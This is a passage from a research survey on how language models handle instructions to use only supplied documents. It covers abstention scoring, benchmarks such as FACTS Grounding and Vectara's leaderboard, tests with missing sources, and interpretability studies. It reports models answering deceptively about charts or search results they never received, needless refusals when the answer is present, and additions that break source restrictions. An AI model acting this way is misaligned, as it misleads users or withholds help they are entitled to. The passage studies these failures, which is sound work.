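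Good results on false documents are therefore weak evidence of how a model handles documents that lack the answer, because a model could follow every false document and still fill every gap from memory. Many users would like such a model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues' "context first" instruction calls for answering from memory when the text is irrelevant, but an instruction to use only the supplied text forbids it.

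### Four outcomes and how tests score them

A model can respond in three ways when the text lacks the answer, and it can also make one kind of mistake when the text contains it. The table compares how these four outcomes rate under a source restriction and under an ordinary accuracy score.

| Is the answer in the text? | Response | Under a source restriction | Under an accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
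| No | Abstains | Correct | No credit |
| No | True answer from memory | Gap-filling | Full credit |
| No | False answer | Gap-filling or a guess | No credit |
| Yes | Abstains | Needless refusal | No credit |

Suppose a company asks 100 questions about a manual that answers 60 of them. A perfectly obedient model gives 60 right answers, abstains on the other 40 and scores 60%. A second model also answers those 40 and gets 15 right, so it scores 75%, but the manual supports none of the 40 extra answers and 25 of them are false.

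OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, asked here without supplied documents. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on about half. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, even though it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

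One remedy is to subtract c points for each wrong answer. If a model has a chance p of being right, guessing then pays only when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing can only help a model's score. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. This penalty discourages wild guesses, but it doesn't discourage a model from answering from memory when the text lacks a famous fact, because the model is nearly certain of the answer. A test of obedience therefore has to record whether the text contains the answer and, when it doesn't, count even a correct answer as a failure.

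Training a model to abstain when it is unsure has the same limitation. A model can have high confidence that Ukraine borders Belarus even when the passage doesn't support the claim. *Twin Worlds* (2026) criticizes most existing abstention methods for neglecting how the supplied evidence influences the answer, and proposes a method that bases the decision to abstain on that evidence.

Scorers also have to decide what counts as an abstention. The AI judge in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) is told to accept "I don't know", other expressions of high uncertainty, and objections to the question, and to reject answers without sufficient caveats. It's unclear how such a judge should treat "The passage doesn't say, but it is probably Ukraine". A user who wanted only the passage's contents would call that gap-filling, even though the model discloses it. Scorers can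 avoid this ambiguity by requiring a fixed code word for abstention, but they then miss refusals worded differently.

### Base models and assistants

Reading comprehension tests have included unanswerable questions since at least SQuAD 2.0 in 2018. Chen, Lin and colleagues later applied the idea to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) with the RGB benchmark. Its "negative rejection" rate is the share of questions a model declines when none of the documents contains the answer. The FaithEval benchmark includes passages with the evidence for the answer removed.

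Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, used the rejection rate to compare base models with instruction-tuned models. Base models have learned only to continue text, while instruction-tuned models have had further training to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer. They tested both versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. The prompt told each model to extract the answer from one of the documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if none contained it.

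When given a single document that lacked the answer, the instruction-tuned Llama 2 followed the instruction to reply "NO-RES" only 30% of the time, and the base version rarely did. The rate tended to fall as the researchers added documents. They suggest that more documents bring more distracting passages, or that a long input weakens the effect of the instruction.

The base models were nevertheless more accurate in almost every comparison. With five documents per question from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the base Llama 2 scored 61% and the instruction-tuned version 46%. Part of this lead came from answers that broke the instruction. The base models more often gave correct answers that none of the documents contained, and the accuracy score gave those answers full credit.

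Cuconasu and colleagues checked how much this mattered by removing the "NO-RES" rule. The instruction-tuned models improved slightly, but the base models still did better, so gap-filling explains only some of their lead. Without the rule, both versions of Llama 2 also gave more true answers from memory, so the rule had suppressed some gap-filling even though these models usually ignored it.

The format of the replies probably exaggerated the difference. When the researchers used the standard chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, the instruction-tuned Llama 2 scored under 4% on Natural Questions. It tended to give wordy replies, and the experiment cut off every reply on that dataset after 15 tokens. But in a second experiment, which allowed 200 tokens and also asked for supporting evidence, its score rose to only 13% at best, so some of the failure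 must have had another cause.

Cuconasu and colleagues conclude that the training that makes a model more trustworthy also makes it less accurate with retrieved documents. Some of that loss is what a user asks for by restricting the model to the supplied text. However, the increase in abstention may be fragile. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned through instruction tuning carries over poorly to other subjects and that further fine-tuning can weaken it.

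### Deciding whether a passage is enough

A test of abstention depends on knowing which passages contain the answer, and benchmarks often mislabel them. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues at Google, 2024) introduced a way to label passages. A passage provides sufficient context for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the passage.

One can apply this definition without knowing the true answer. The passage that puts Brazil between Belarus and Romania is sufficient because it supports a definite answer of the right kind. The label therefore suits instructions to use only the supplied text, since these concern what the text states.

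Joren and colleagues give several examples of passages that come close to containing the answer. A passage stating that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. If the passage also mentions a train from Paris to Marseille, they count it as sufficient. That requires knowing that Marseille is in France, so their definition allows some background knowledge, as a reasonable reader would.

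Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled the passages automatically, using the definition and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. Checking only whether the passage contained the words of the true answer matched on 81%. That check fails when a passage contains those words but doesn't answer the question. For example, the list of Ukraine's neighbours with Belarus removed still contains the true answer, "Ukraine", but no longer has the information needed to reach it.

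They then labelled the passages in three question sets. The result was most striking for Musique, whose questions require a model to combine two to four facts. Although Joren and colleagues used only the questions that its creators consider answerable, the labeller marked the passages insufficient for 55.4% of them. Some of those labels must be wrong, and cutting the passages at 6,000 tokens may have removed a few answers. Still, a researcher who assumed the passages were always sufficient would record many correct abstentions as needless refusals.

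### Answering anyway

When the passages were insufficient, the leading models of 2024 still gave the correct answer 35% to 62% of the time. They also gave many false answers, which overall tended to outnumber abstentions, especially on questions that needed several facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained more than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro and gave fewer correct answers. If the models had been told to use only the passages, this would have made it the most obedient of the three.

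Joren and colleagues' ideal model combines the passage with what it learned in training and abstains only if the two together are not enough. They therefore don't treat correct answers as lapses when the passage lacks the answer. Their results describe what models do with insufficient passages, and can't be used to measure how often models disobey an instruction to use only the supplied text.

Not every correct answer came from memory. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right half the time. In other cases, the labeller made a mistake or the model correctly guessed what an ambiguous question meant. Counting true answers to unanswerable questions can therefore overstate gap-filling as well as understate it.

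Some passages contain only part of the information needed to answer the question. One question asks which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The passage lists the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so to answer, the model has to supply the role itself, which clearly breaks an instruction to use only the passage. Another question depends on recognizing that the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. The passage doesn't state this, but few users would object to a model inferring it, so the violation is less clear.

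Joren and colleagues removed every question that a model could answer without documents, but models still answered some of the remaining questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. Guesses and labelling errors may explain some of these, but partial documents also help a model use information from its training. For example, a model might be unable to name the star of *Claudine's Return* without documents, but able to identify her television role once a passage names her. Comparing a model's answers with its closed-book answers would miss this.

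Simply having a document seems to make models more likely to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it had no documents and on 18.6% when it had some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's fell from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this decline is appropriate because documents often supply the answer. But models also give false answers when the passages are insufficient, which suggests that relevant-looking text itself makes them more likely to answer.

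### Choosing when to answer

Joren and colleagues used their labels to build a filter that decides whether to show a model's answer or abstain. It combines two signals. One is the model's own confidence, q. For commercial models, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each. For open models, which are cheaper to run repeatedly, they sampled 20 answers and had the model judge several times whether its answer was correct. The other signal, s, is 1 if a small labelling model finds the passage sufficient and 0 if it doesn't. In simplified form, the filter scores each answer as

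score = σ(a + b × q + d × s)

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a, b and d are weights fitted on questions with known outcomes. The system abstains when the score falls below a threshold. A hospital could set a high threshold and accept fewer answers, while a service for creative writing could set a low one.

When the system answered the same share of questions, its answers were usually more accurate with the combined filter than with confidence alone. On HotpotQA, accuracy improved by more than 10 percentage points for the open model Gemma 27B when the filter let through only the safest answers, and by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro when the system answered about 70% of the questions. The combined filter did not improve Gemma's accuracy on Musique, where the fitted weight on the sufficiency label was zero.

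This filter suits users who want true answers. If a model is confident enough, its answer can pass even when the passage is insufficient, so a famous fact could get through. A developer enforcing a source restriction would instead make the model abstain whenever the passage is insufficient (s = 0). Joren and colleagues reject that simpler rule as heavy-handed because it discards correct answers, but those include answers the restriction was meant to exclude.

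The simpler rule would make mistakes in both directions. The published accuracy figures for the Gemini labeller imply that it wrongly rejected 4 of the 62 sufficient passages in the human-labelled set and wrongly accepted 4 of the 53 insufficient ones. On similar cases, a developer who used it to decide when the model should answer could expect needless refusals for roughly 6% of sufficient passages, while about 8% of insufficient passages would still reach the model. The smaller labeller that Joren and colleagues used in their filter was less accurate, at 88%.

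### Gap-filling against needless refusal

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing a source restriction in their near-miss test of 39 open models, which they instructed to answer only from the passage. Most of the models answered when they should have refused more often than the reverse.

Models also sometimes refuse to answer when the text contains the answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found this when they restricted older models to the supplied text. Such refusals seem rare in newer models on very easy documents, since the newer models in the one-sentence test almost always gave the document's answer.

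Whether needless refusals or unsupported answers matter more depends on how often the text lacks the answer. Suppose a model needlessly refuses 5% of the questions a manual covers and answers 33% of those it doesn't cover. The second figure is the rate for Llama-3.3-70B in Zhang and colleagues' test. If the manual covers 90 of every 100 questions, the model will give four or five needless refusals and about three unsupported answers. If the manual covers only 50, the model will give two or three needless refusals and more than 16 unsupported answers. A user who sees a refusal can also look up the answer, but can't recognize an unsupported answer just by reading it.

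Published figures often cover either failures to abstain or needless refusals, but not both. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions in AbstentionBench that called for it, compared with 44% for o3. The benchmark includes many kinds of unanswerable question, such as vague ones and ones with false premises, so it doesn't directly test source restrictions. According to *EARS* (2026), the benchmark's main finding is that even strong reasoning models often answer when they should abstain. But the 53% measures recall, and a model that refused every question would score 100%. Without the rate of needless refusals, the figure doesn't show whether gpt-5-thinking is better than o3 at recognizing unanswerable questions or just more cautious.

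### When the source is missing altogether

In the extreme case, the model never receives the source the user asks about. OpenAI tested this by removing every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and counting how often models answered as if the images were there. *Introducing GPT-5* reports that o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

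The improvement followed training aimed at this failure. OpenAI removed important content from users' requests, disabled tools and set impossible coding tasks, then rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do what the user asked. GPT-5's result shows that a developer can greatly reduce the problem, but later models did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, separated prompts that demanded a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", from more lenient ones. The table gives the percentage of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive. All the GPT models are the "thinking" versions.

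| Model | Format not separated | Strict format | Lenient format |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.7 | | |
| GPT-5 | 9 | | |
| GPT-5.1 | | 34.3 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | | 88.8 | 54 |

The rise from 9% to 34% may partly reflect changes to the test, but OpenAI ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 side by side. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.2's result to conflicting instructions. A model told to output only an integer can't explain that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the format.

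Stricter obedience to the format can explain the difference between GPT-5.2's scores on the strict and lenient prompts, but it explains only part of the change from GPT-5.1. When GPT-5.2 was free to explain, it still answered more than half the time, 20 points more often than GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also did no worse on the strict prompts than on the lenient ones, so the format doesn't force a model to invent an answer.

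The same conflict can easily arise with documents. If a user asks for the notice period in a contract and writes "use only this contract and reply with just the number of days", the model has no permitted way to report that the contract doesn't give one. Adding "or write NOT STATED" to the instruction removes the conflict.

These figures measure failure to abstain more than use of memory. A model is unlikely to remember the exact value of a point in an obscure chart, so most of its answers are probably guesses from the wording of the question. OpenAI's rates also don't separate true answers from false ones. If a user asked for a summary of a famous report that failed to upload, the model would rely much more on memory, and the summary might be largely correct.

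A model that handles one kind of missing source well may handle another badly. When OpenAI made a browsing tool return errors, o3 gave deceptive responses 61% of the time and GPT-5 11%. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were both near 9%, even though GPT-5.2 had become much worse with missing images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for more context in health conversations where information might be missing.

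The newest results, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), come from a test of tasks that would normally require a search, run with the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standing instructions that discourage this behavior in its own products, so users of those products should see fewer failures. Given GPT-5.2's uneven record, Astra's success with a missing search tool is only weak evidence about how it would handle a missing document.

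There is less evidence on missing files. The nearest equivalent in OpenAI's tests is a coding task that doesn't match the code the model has been given access to. GPT-5.2 tended to try to write the whole codebase from scratch. OpenAI calls this "arguably benign", since the model made a real attempt at the task and didn't falsely claim success. Recreating a missing document would be harder to defend, because a lawyer who needs the terms of a particular contract can't use one that the model reconstructed from its knowledge of similar contracts.

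*AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay that Hetzscholdt (2026) published under Claude's name, describes how files fail to reach the model in ordinary use. An upload can fail without an error message, a scanned PDF may contain no readable text, and a link may lead to a login page. The model then has only the request, the file name and its training to work from. The essay takes its main figure from OpenAI's image test and gives no failure rate for documents, so the problem is plausible but the essay doesn't show how common it is.

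A truncated file is harder to detect than a missing one. If software cuts a lease off after page 20 and the notice period is on page 31, a model that replies "the lease gives no notice period" has followed the instruction to use only the supplied text but misled the user. The reply "The text I received ends at page 20 and gives no notice period" would follow the instruction and be useful, but the model can give it only if it can tell that the text is incomplete.

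## Obedience in long documents and working products

Most tests of source restrictions give a model a short passage and a question with a one-line answer. At work, people more often attach a report and ask for a summary or an explanation. The model then writes many sentences, any of which could bring in outside knowledge. Two public leaderboards use such tasks and tell every model to rely only on the supplied text. Models fail them far more often than they failed the one-sentence test, although some of the failures don't involve outside knowledge.

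### How FACTS Grounding works

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 1,719 examples. Each consists of a document, a request about it and a standing instruction to use only that document. One of these instructions ends "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources." About half of the examples concern medicine or law, and the others cover technology, finance and retail. Google publishes half of the examples and keeps the rest private so that developers can't tune their models to all of them.

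The longest documents have 32,000 tokens, or about 20,000 words. The typical one may be much shorter, since *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four examples of about 900 to 2,100 tokens each.

Language models judge each response with two checks, one of which is whether it does what the user asked. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the judges disqualify the reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" because it gives no reasons, even though it agrees with the supplied report. Without this check, a model could get a high score by writing almost nothing.

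The other check is whether the prompt supports every claim that needs support. A single unsupported claim fails the whole response. Each judge's score is the share of responses that pass both checks, and the model's final score is the average across the judges.

The people who wrote the requests chose ones that a model could answer from the document, and avoided any that needed expert knowledge, calculation, logical reasoning or an opinion about the author's intent. So the benchmark gives little evidence about what a model does when the answer is missing or when it has to make a judgment. It probably also seldom tests whether a model follows a document that contradicts its training, because the documents come from the web without planted errors and should mostly agree with what the model learned. It mainly tests whether a model can write a full answer without adding anything from outside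 the document.

Some of the instructions make it harder for a model to use only the supplied text. In one example, the model must use only a text of about 900 tokens on economic systems to answer which famous economists the text mentions. The prompt also requires an explanation in every section, with exactly three bullet points. If the text mentions an economist only in passing, the model may have to either break the format or add outside knowledge about that person. GPT-5.2 faced a similar conflict when OpenAI asked it for an integer from a missing chart.

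### What the FACTS scores show

Version 2 of the benchmark, from December 2025, keeps the same prompts but uses new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The table gives selected results with 95% confidence intervals. The last column comes from a companion test and shows how many difficult trivia questions each model answered correctly without any document.

| Model | Grounding score (%) | Correct without a document (%) |
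|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 ± 2.0 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 ± 2.1 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 ± 2.1 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 ± 2.1 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 ± 3.3 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 ± 2.3 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 ± 2.3 | 51.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 ± 2.2 | 57.1 |

Newer models didn't always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's score fell almost 20 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, from about 70% to about 50%. Chance is unlikely to explain either drop. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led the benchmark with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). A company that upgrades the model behind its help desk therefore can't assume that the new one will keep to the manual as well as the old one did.

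GPT-5.2 led on the summarising test even though it lost about 31 points in *Task Matters* when passages contradicted what it had learned in training. The two results are compatible, because a model can be good at summarising a truthful document without additions and still have trouble using one that conflicts with its training.

In Google's tests of 15 models, the ones that know the most do not have the lowest grounding scores, so the results give no sign that greater knowledge makes models harder to restrict. The correlation between knowledge and grounding scores is about +0.3, which is too weak to mean much in so small a group. Knowledge might still make models stray more, but the effect could be hidden because models that know more also tend to follow instructions better. Zhang and colleagues compared models within the same family and found that larger ones usually gave more true answers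 that were not in the passage.

Gemini 2.5 Pro may have broken the restriction less often than its score of 74% suggests. On a set of responses that people had also rated, the two judges rejected an average of 22% of those that people accepted. Even a model that never strayed from the text might therefore score only about 78%, close to what the best models now get. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of judges. For the original version, LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%. With the new judges, the two models scored about 14 and 15 points lower on the same prompts.

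The length of the responses matters as well. Suppose that a response contains n claims and that each has an independent chance u of lacking support. The response passes the grounding check with probability

(1 − u)ⁿ

A model that goes wrong on 1.2% of its claims would pass about 70% of the time on responses with 30 claims, 89% of the time on responses with 10, and almost 99% of the time on responses with only one. GPT-5's score on FACTS is thus compatible with near-perfect results on one-sentence documents, but long summaries can still be expected to contain an addition fairly often.

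### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, which sells RAG software, runs the other leaderboard. In the new version, launched in late 2025, each model summarises more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. About half are easy to follow, such as a first-person piece about panic attacks. The rest are more complex, such as a reference manual that explains how the pins on a chip determine how a device starts up.

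The prompt restricts the model to the information in the passage and adds, "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." The summary can't exceed a fifth of the article's length. If the text is missing or insufficient, the model has to abstain by replying with a fixed sentence saying that it can't summarise the text.

Vectara's own support checker, HHEM, then compares each summary with the article and scores it between 0 and 1. A summary scoring below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that count as hallucinations, leaving out articles the model declined to summarise. Vectara reports refusals separately, since a model could otherwise improve its rate by declining the difficult articles.

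Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smallest and cheapest models, had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. Versions of Mistral Large, DeepSeek-V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 had slightly higher rates. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, or about one summary in seven. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones and generally rose with article length.

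A model can have a low hallucination rate without being better at following the restriction. Copying a few sentences from the article almost guarantees an accurate summary, while explaining the article in new words leaves more room for error. FACTS disqualifies responses that are too thin to be useful, but Vectara's hallucination rate includes no such check. The ban on inference also makes the task stricter than ordinary grounding, which allows conclusions that follow from the text.

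### Why some reasoning models did worse

Vectara had noticed that some reasoning models hallucinated more often than comparable ordinary models on its older leaderboard, which used about 1,000 articles. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, had a hallucination rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for V3. An early Qwen reasoning model had a rate of 16.1%, compared with 3.0% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The differences were much smaller for OpenAI's models (2.4% for o1 and 1.5% for GPT-4o) and Google's (1.8% for the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.3% for the ordinary version).

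Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* tests whether R1's reasoning caused its hallucinations. The researchers put the text that R1 wrote while thinking about each article into V3's prompt, and V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. When they instead told V3 to think step by step, its rate fell to 1.5%. If writing out a chain of reasoning were enough to introduce unsupported claims, V3's rate should have risen in at least one of these conditions.

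The summaries suggested another explanation, which Vectara calls "overhelping". An article about the television show *Weekly Idol* named its two hosts, and R1 added that the show was South Korean. Another article reported that police had found "plants" in "an elaborate grow house", and R1 called it a cannabis grow house. A third gave figures up to 14 March for a disease that had spread to around 150 countries, and R1 identified it as COVID-19.

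These additions are all correct, but they still count as fallback because the prompt told R1 to stick to the article. Some are more serious than others. Most adults would recognise the pandemic from the description, so few users would object to seeing it named. A reader who knew nothing about Korean television might not have guessed where the show came from. The word "cannabis" could matter a good deal to a lawyer who needed to know exactly what the police had said.

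True additions of this kind seem to make up a large share of R1's unsupported content. In a sample of 50 R1 summaries, human reviewers found unsupported content in 46 and judged it harmless in 33 of those 46. But Vectara had picked articles on which its checker passed one model's summary and failed the other's, so the proportion may not hold for R1's summaries in general.

In Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*, Ofer Mendelevitch of Vectara blamed R1's hallucinations on the training that turned V3 into a reasoning model, during which DeepSeek may not have done enough to preserve V3's other abilities. That fits the experiment in which V3 wrote out its reasoning without R1's training and didn't get worse. It's still a guess, because Vectara couldn't train R1 differently and compare the results.

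Several reasoning models still had high rates on the new leaderboard, but those results don't compare otherwise similar models with and without reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro differs from Flash-Lite in size, training and writing style as well as in how much it reasons.

Other tests don't show a general penalty for reasoning. On FACTS, o3 scored 9 points below GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, but GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led FACTS in December 2025, is also a reasoning model. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode came first among the 37 models in *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a Chinese-language test from the University of Hong Kong. That ranking combined faithfulness to the user's context with accuracy about the world, so a model could do well partly by knowing more.

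More reasoning can indirectly add errors by making answers longer. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, researchers in Switzerland and Germany found that reasoning reduced errors on their HalluHard test, but that extra reasoning effort didn't reliably reduce them further. Models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims, any of which could be wrong. HalluHard doesn't restrict models to a document, but longer answers are also more likely to fail any test that rejects a response for one unsupported claim. A length cap, like the one in Vectara's prompt, should limit this effect without removing it.

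### Why the two scores can't be compared

GPT-5's results on FACTS and Vectara's leaderboard aren't directly comparable because the tasks and scoring differ. Its 69.6% score on FACTS leaves 30.4% of responses failing, about three times its hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard, but not all of those failures are hallucinations. FACTS also counts unhelpful responses as failures, and it includes questions, explanations and comparisons as well as summaries. Vectara's leaderboard uses only short summaries and leaves refusals out of the rate.

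Scoring methods would give different results even on the same tasks. In *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, Vectara scored the same summaries with its own checker and with the method from the original FACTS benchmark, using two of the three FACTS judges at a time. The table gives the percentage of summaries each method marked as hallucinated. The ranges cover the three possible pairs of judges.

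| Model | Vectara's checker | FACTS method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3 | 3.1–4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9 | 2.0–3.0 |
| o1 | 2.4 | 0.9–1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 1.4–1.9 |

For R1, Vectara's checker found at least three times as many failures as the FACTS method did in the same text. The two methods also ranked o1 and GPT-4o in opposite orders for faithfulness, but those gaps amount to only five to nine summaries across 1,000 articles.

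The disagreement over R1 matters for measuring obedience. In Vectara's follow-up tests, language models acting as judges overlooked most of the additions that were true but missing from the source, perhaps because a judge that learned in training that *Weekly Idol* is South Korean does not flag the phrase. If so, a leaderboard that relies on such judges will miss many of the additions that a source restriction is meant to prevent. However, Vectara selected the sample using its own checker's verdicts, which favoured its product.

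### Why neither score is a fallback rate

Suppose a company's annual report shows a 4% fall in revenue but gives no cause. One model's summary misreports the fall as 14%. Another includes an invented factory strike. A third adds a correct fact from the model's training, that the company lost its largest customer that year. Both leaderboards would fail all three summaries, but only the third contains knowledge the model was told not to use. To measure fallback, a researcher would have to sort the failures by cause, which neither leaderboard does.

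Both scores also miss cases where the model's knowledge of later events affected which parts of the report it included in its summary. They can therefore overestimate or underestimate fallback, and the published figures don't show which.

Each company also has a commercial interest in the results. Google designed FACTS, and its own models took three of the top four places for grounding in December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a co-judge on the benchmark. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that models tend to favour their own output, so they use judges from two companies. Favouritism can't explain the whole ranking, because three of OpenAI's models finished in the bottom four. Still, Anthropic and xAI have models on the leaderboard but none among the judges. The journalism network Hacks/Hackers, in *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, advises caution about the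 specific rankings and calls for replication by researchers with no ties to an AI company.

Vectara sells the checker that produces its scores and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and it offers both to readers at the end of its announcement of the new leaderboard. A leaderboard on which famous models do badly is good advertising for these products. Vectara keeps the test articles private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Its researchers have openly acknowledged the weaknesses of automatic checking, citing the limits of existing methods when they introduced another checker, FaithJudge, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025).

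### Products that promise to use the user's sources

Some products build the restriction in, so users don't have to write it themselves. The best known is Google's NotebookLM, renamed Gemini Notebook in July 2026, which answers questions about documents that a user has uploaded. On the product's page, *Gemini Notebook* (2026), Google describes it as a partner for research and thinking, "grounded in the information you trust". That doesn't promise that answers will use only the uploaded documents, because an answer can be grounded in them, in the everyday sense, and still contain a sentence or two from somewhere else.

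*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested NotebookLM, ChatGPT and Gemini on a common task in journalism, answering questions from a collection of documents. Hallucinations appeared in 13% of NotebookLM's responses, compared with 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini. The paper describes the 40% rate as too high for reporters to use either tool without supervision.

NotebookLM runs on Google's Gemini models, so the gap between it and the Gemini app suggests that a product's design can matter as much as its model. But the two products may have used different versions of Gemini at the time, and the study doesn't show which features of NotebookLM helped. Google and OpenAI have both replaced their models since then, so the rates describe the 2025 products.

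At a rate of 13% per response, a journalist who asked NotebookLM ten questions would have about a 75% chance of getting at least one response with unsupported content, assuming the errors were independent (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

The tools mostly erred by adding confident analysis that the documents didn't support, describing documents in ways that nothing in them justified, and turning opinions that the documents attributed to someone into statements of fact. If a tenant's lawyer writes that the landlord acted in bad faith, for example, a summary might report as fact that the landlord acted in bad faith. The tools didn't invent people or organisations or get numbers wrong, which are the kinds of errors that fact-checkers look for.

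A model can make that last kind of error without any outside knowledge, just by dropping the words "the tenant's lawyer argues". Unsupported analysis is harder to classify. A model might draw it from what it learned about similar disputes, or just imitate the confident style of the reports it was trained on. The 13% is therefore better read as an upper limit on visible fallback in NotebookLM's responses than as an estimate of it. These errors also suggest a different problem from the one in R1's summaries, where correct outside facts seem to have been the main fault.

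A reader checking the output can catch an added fact by searching the document and not finding it. An opinion that has lost its attribution is harder to catch because it is in the document, often in almost the same words, so a quick search would seem to confirm it. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* argues that newsroom tests should treat this sort of overconfidence as seriously as factual errors, and current classifications of hallucinations don't explicitly cover it.

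Products that search for their own sources have a related weakness. HalluHard covers legal cases, medical guidelines, research questions and programming, and it scores separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. On the research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of errors in the references themselves from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of content that the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. The users in this test hadn't restricted the model to any text, so the figures don't measure obedience. They do show that a working link is poor evidence that an answer came from the linked page, because checking only that the source exists would miss most of the remaining errors.

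## How parametric knowledge and supplied text compete inside the model

When the supplied text supports a claim in a model's answer, the answer alone can't show whether the claim came from that text or from memory. To find out, researchers have to examine the computation that produced each word. This could also help show how an instruction to use only the supplied text works. The instruction might switch off parametric knowledge, so that the model never retrieves its trained answer. Or it might only give the supplied text more weight, so that the trained answer is still available but the model doesn't give it. In that case, a harder question or a change of wording could bring the trained answer back.

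Outsiders can do this work only on models with public parameters, and most of the studies use models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

### How two answers reach the last word

A model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, its running state, and updates that state in a stack of layers. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, write one update as

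xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where xₗ is a token's state after layer l, aₗ is what the attention heads add and mₗ is what the feed-forward layer adds. An attention head brings in information from other tokens, and draws most on those to which it gives the highest weight. A feed-forward layer works on one token at a time, and many researchers think that these layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a probability for every possible next token.

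Jin and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, processes prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They kept only questions that the model could answer without the false sentence. They then disabled one part of the network at a time and measured how much the probability of the answer changed.

Early feed-forward layers add associated information to the states of words such as "France". Attention heads then carry information about the question to the final token, first that it asks for a capital and then which country it asks about. The two answers conflict only in the second half of the network, where some heads bring "Rome" to the final token from the false sentence and others bring "Paris" from what the model associates with France.

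Part of the support for "Paris" came through the document. When GPT-2 XL gave its trained answer, blocking the final token's access to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, but blocking its access to "France" in the false sentence made "Paris" less likely. A document that names a familiar subject therefore also activates what the model has learned about that subject, which fits Tighidet and colleagues' results on half-invented texts.

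Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a true sentence and a false one together. It gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, and it copied "Paris" from the true sentence instead of retrieving it from memory. The true sentence came first in their template, so its position may have helped. If memory did guide the choice, it influenced an answer that seemed to come only from the supplied text.

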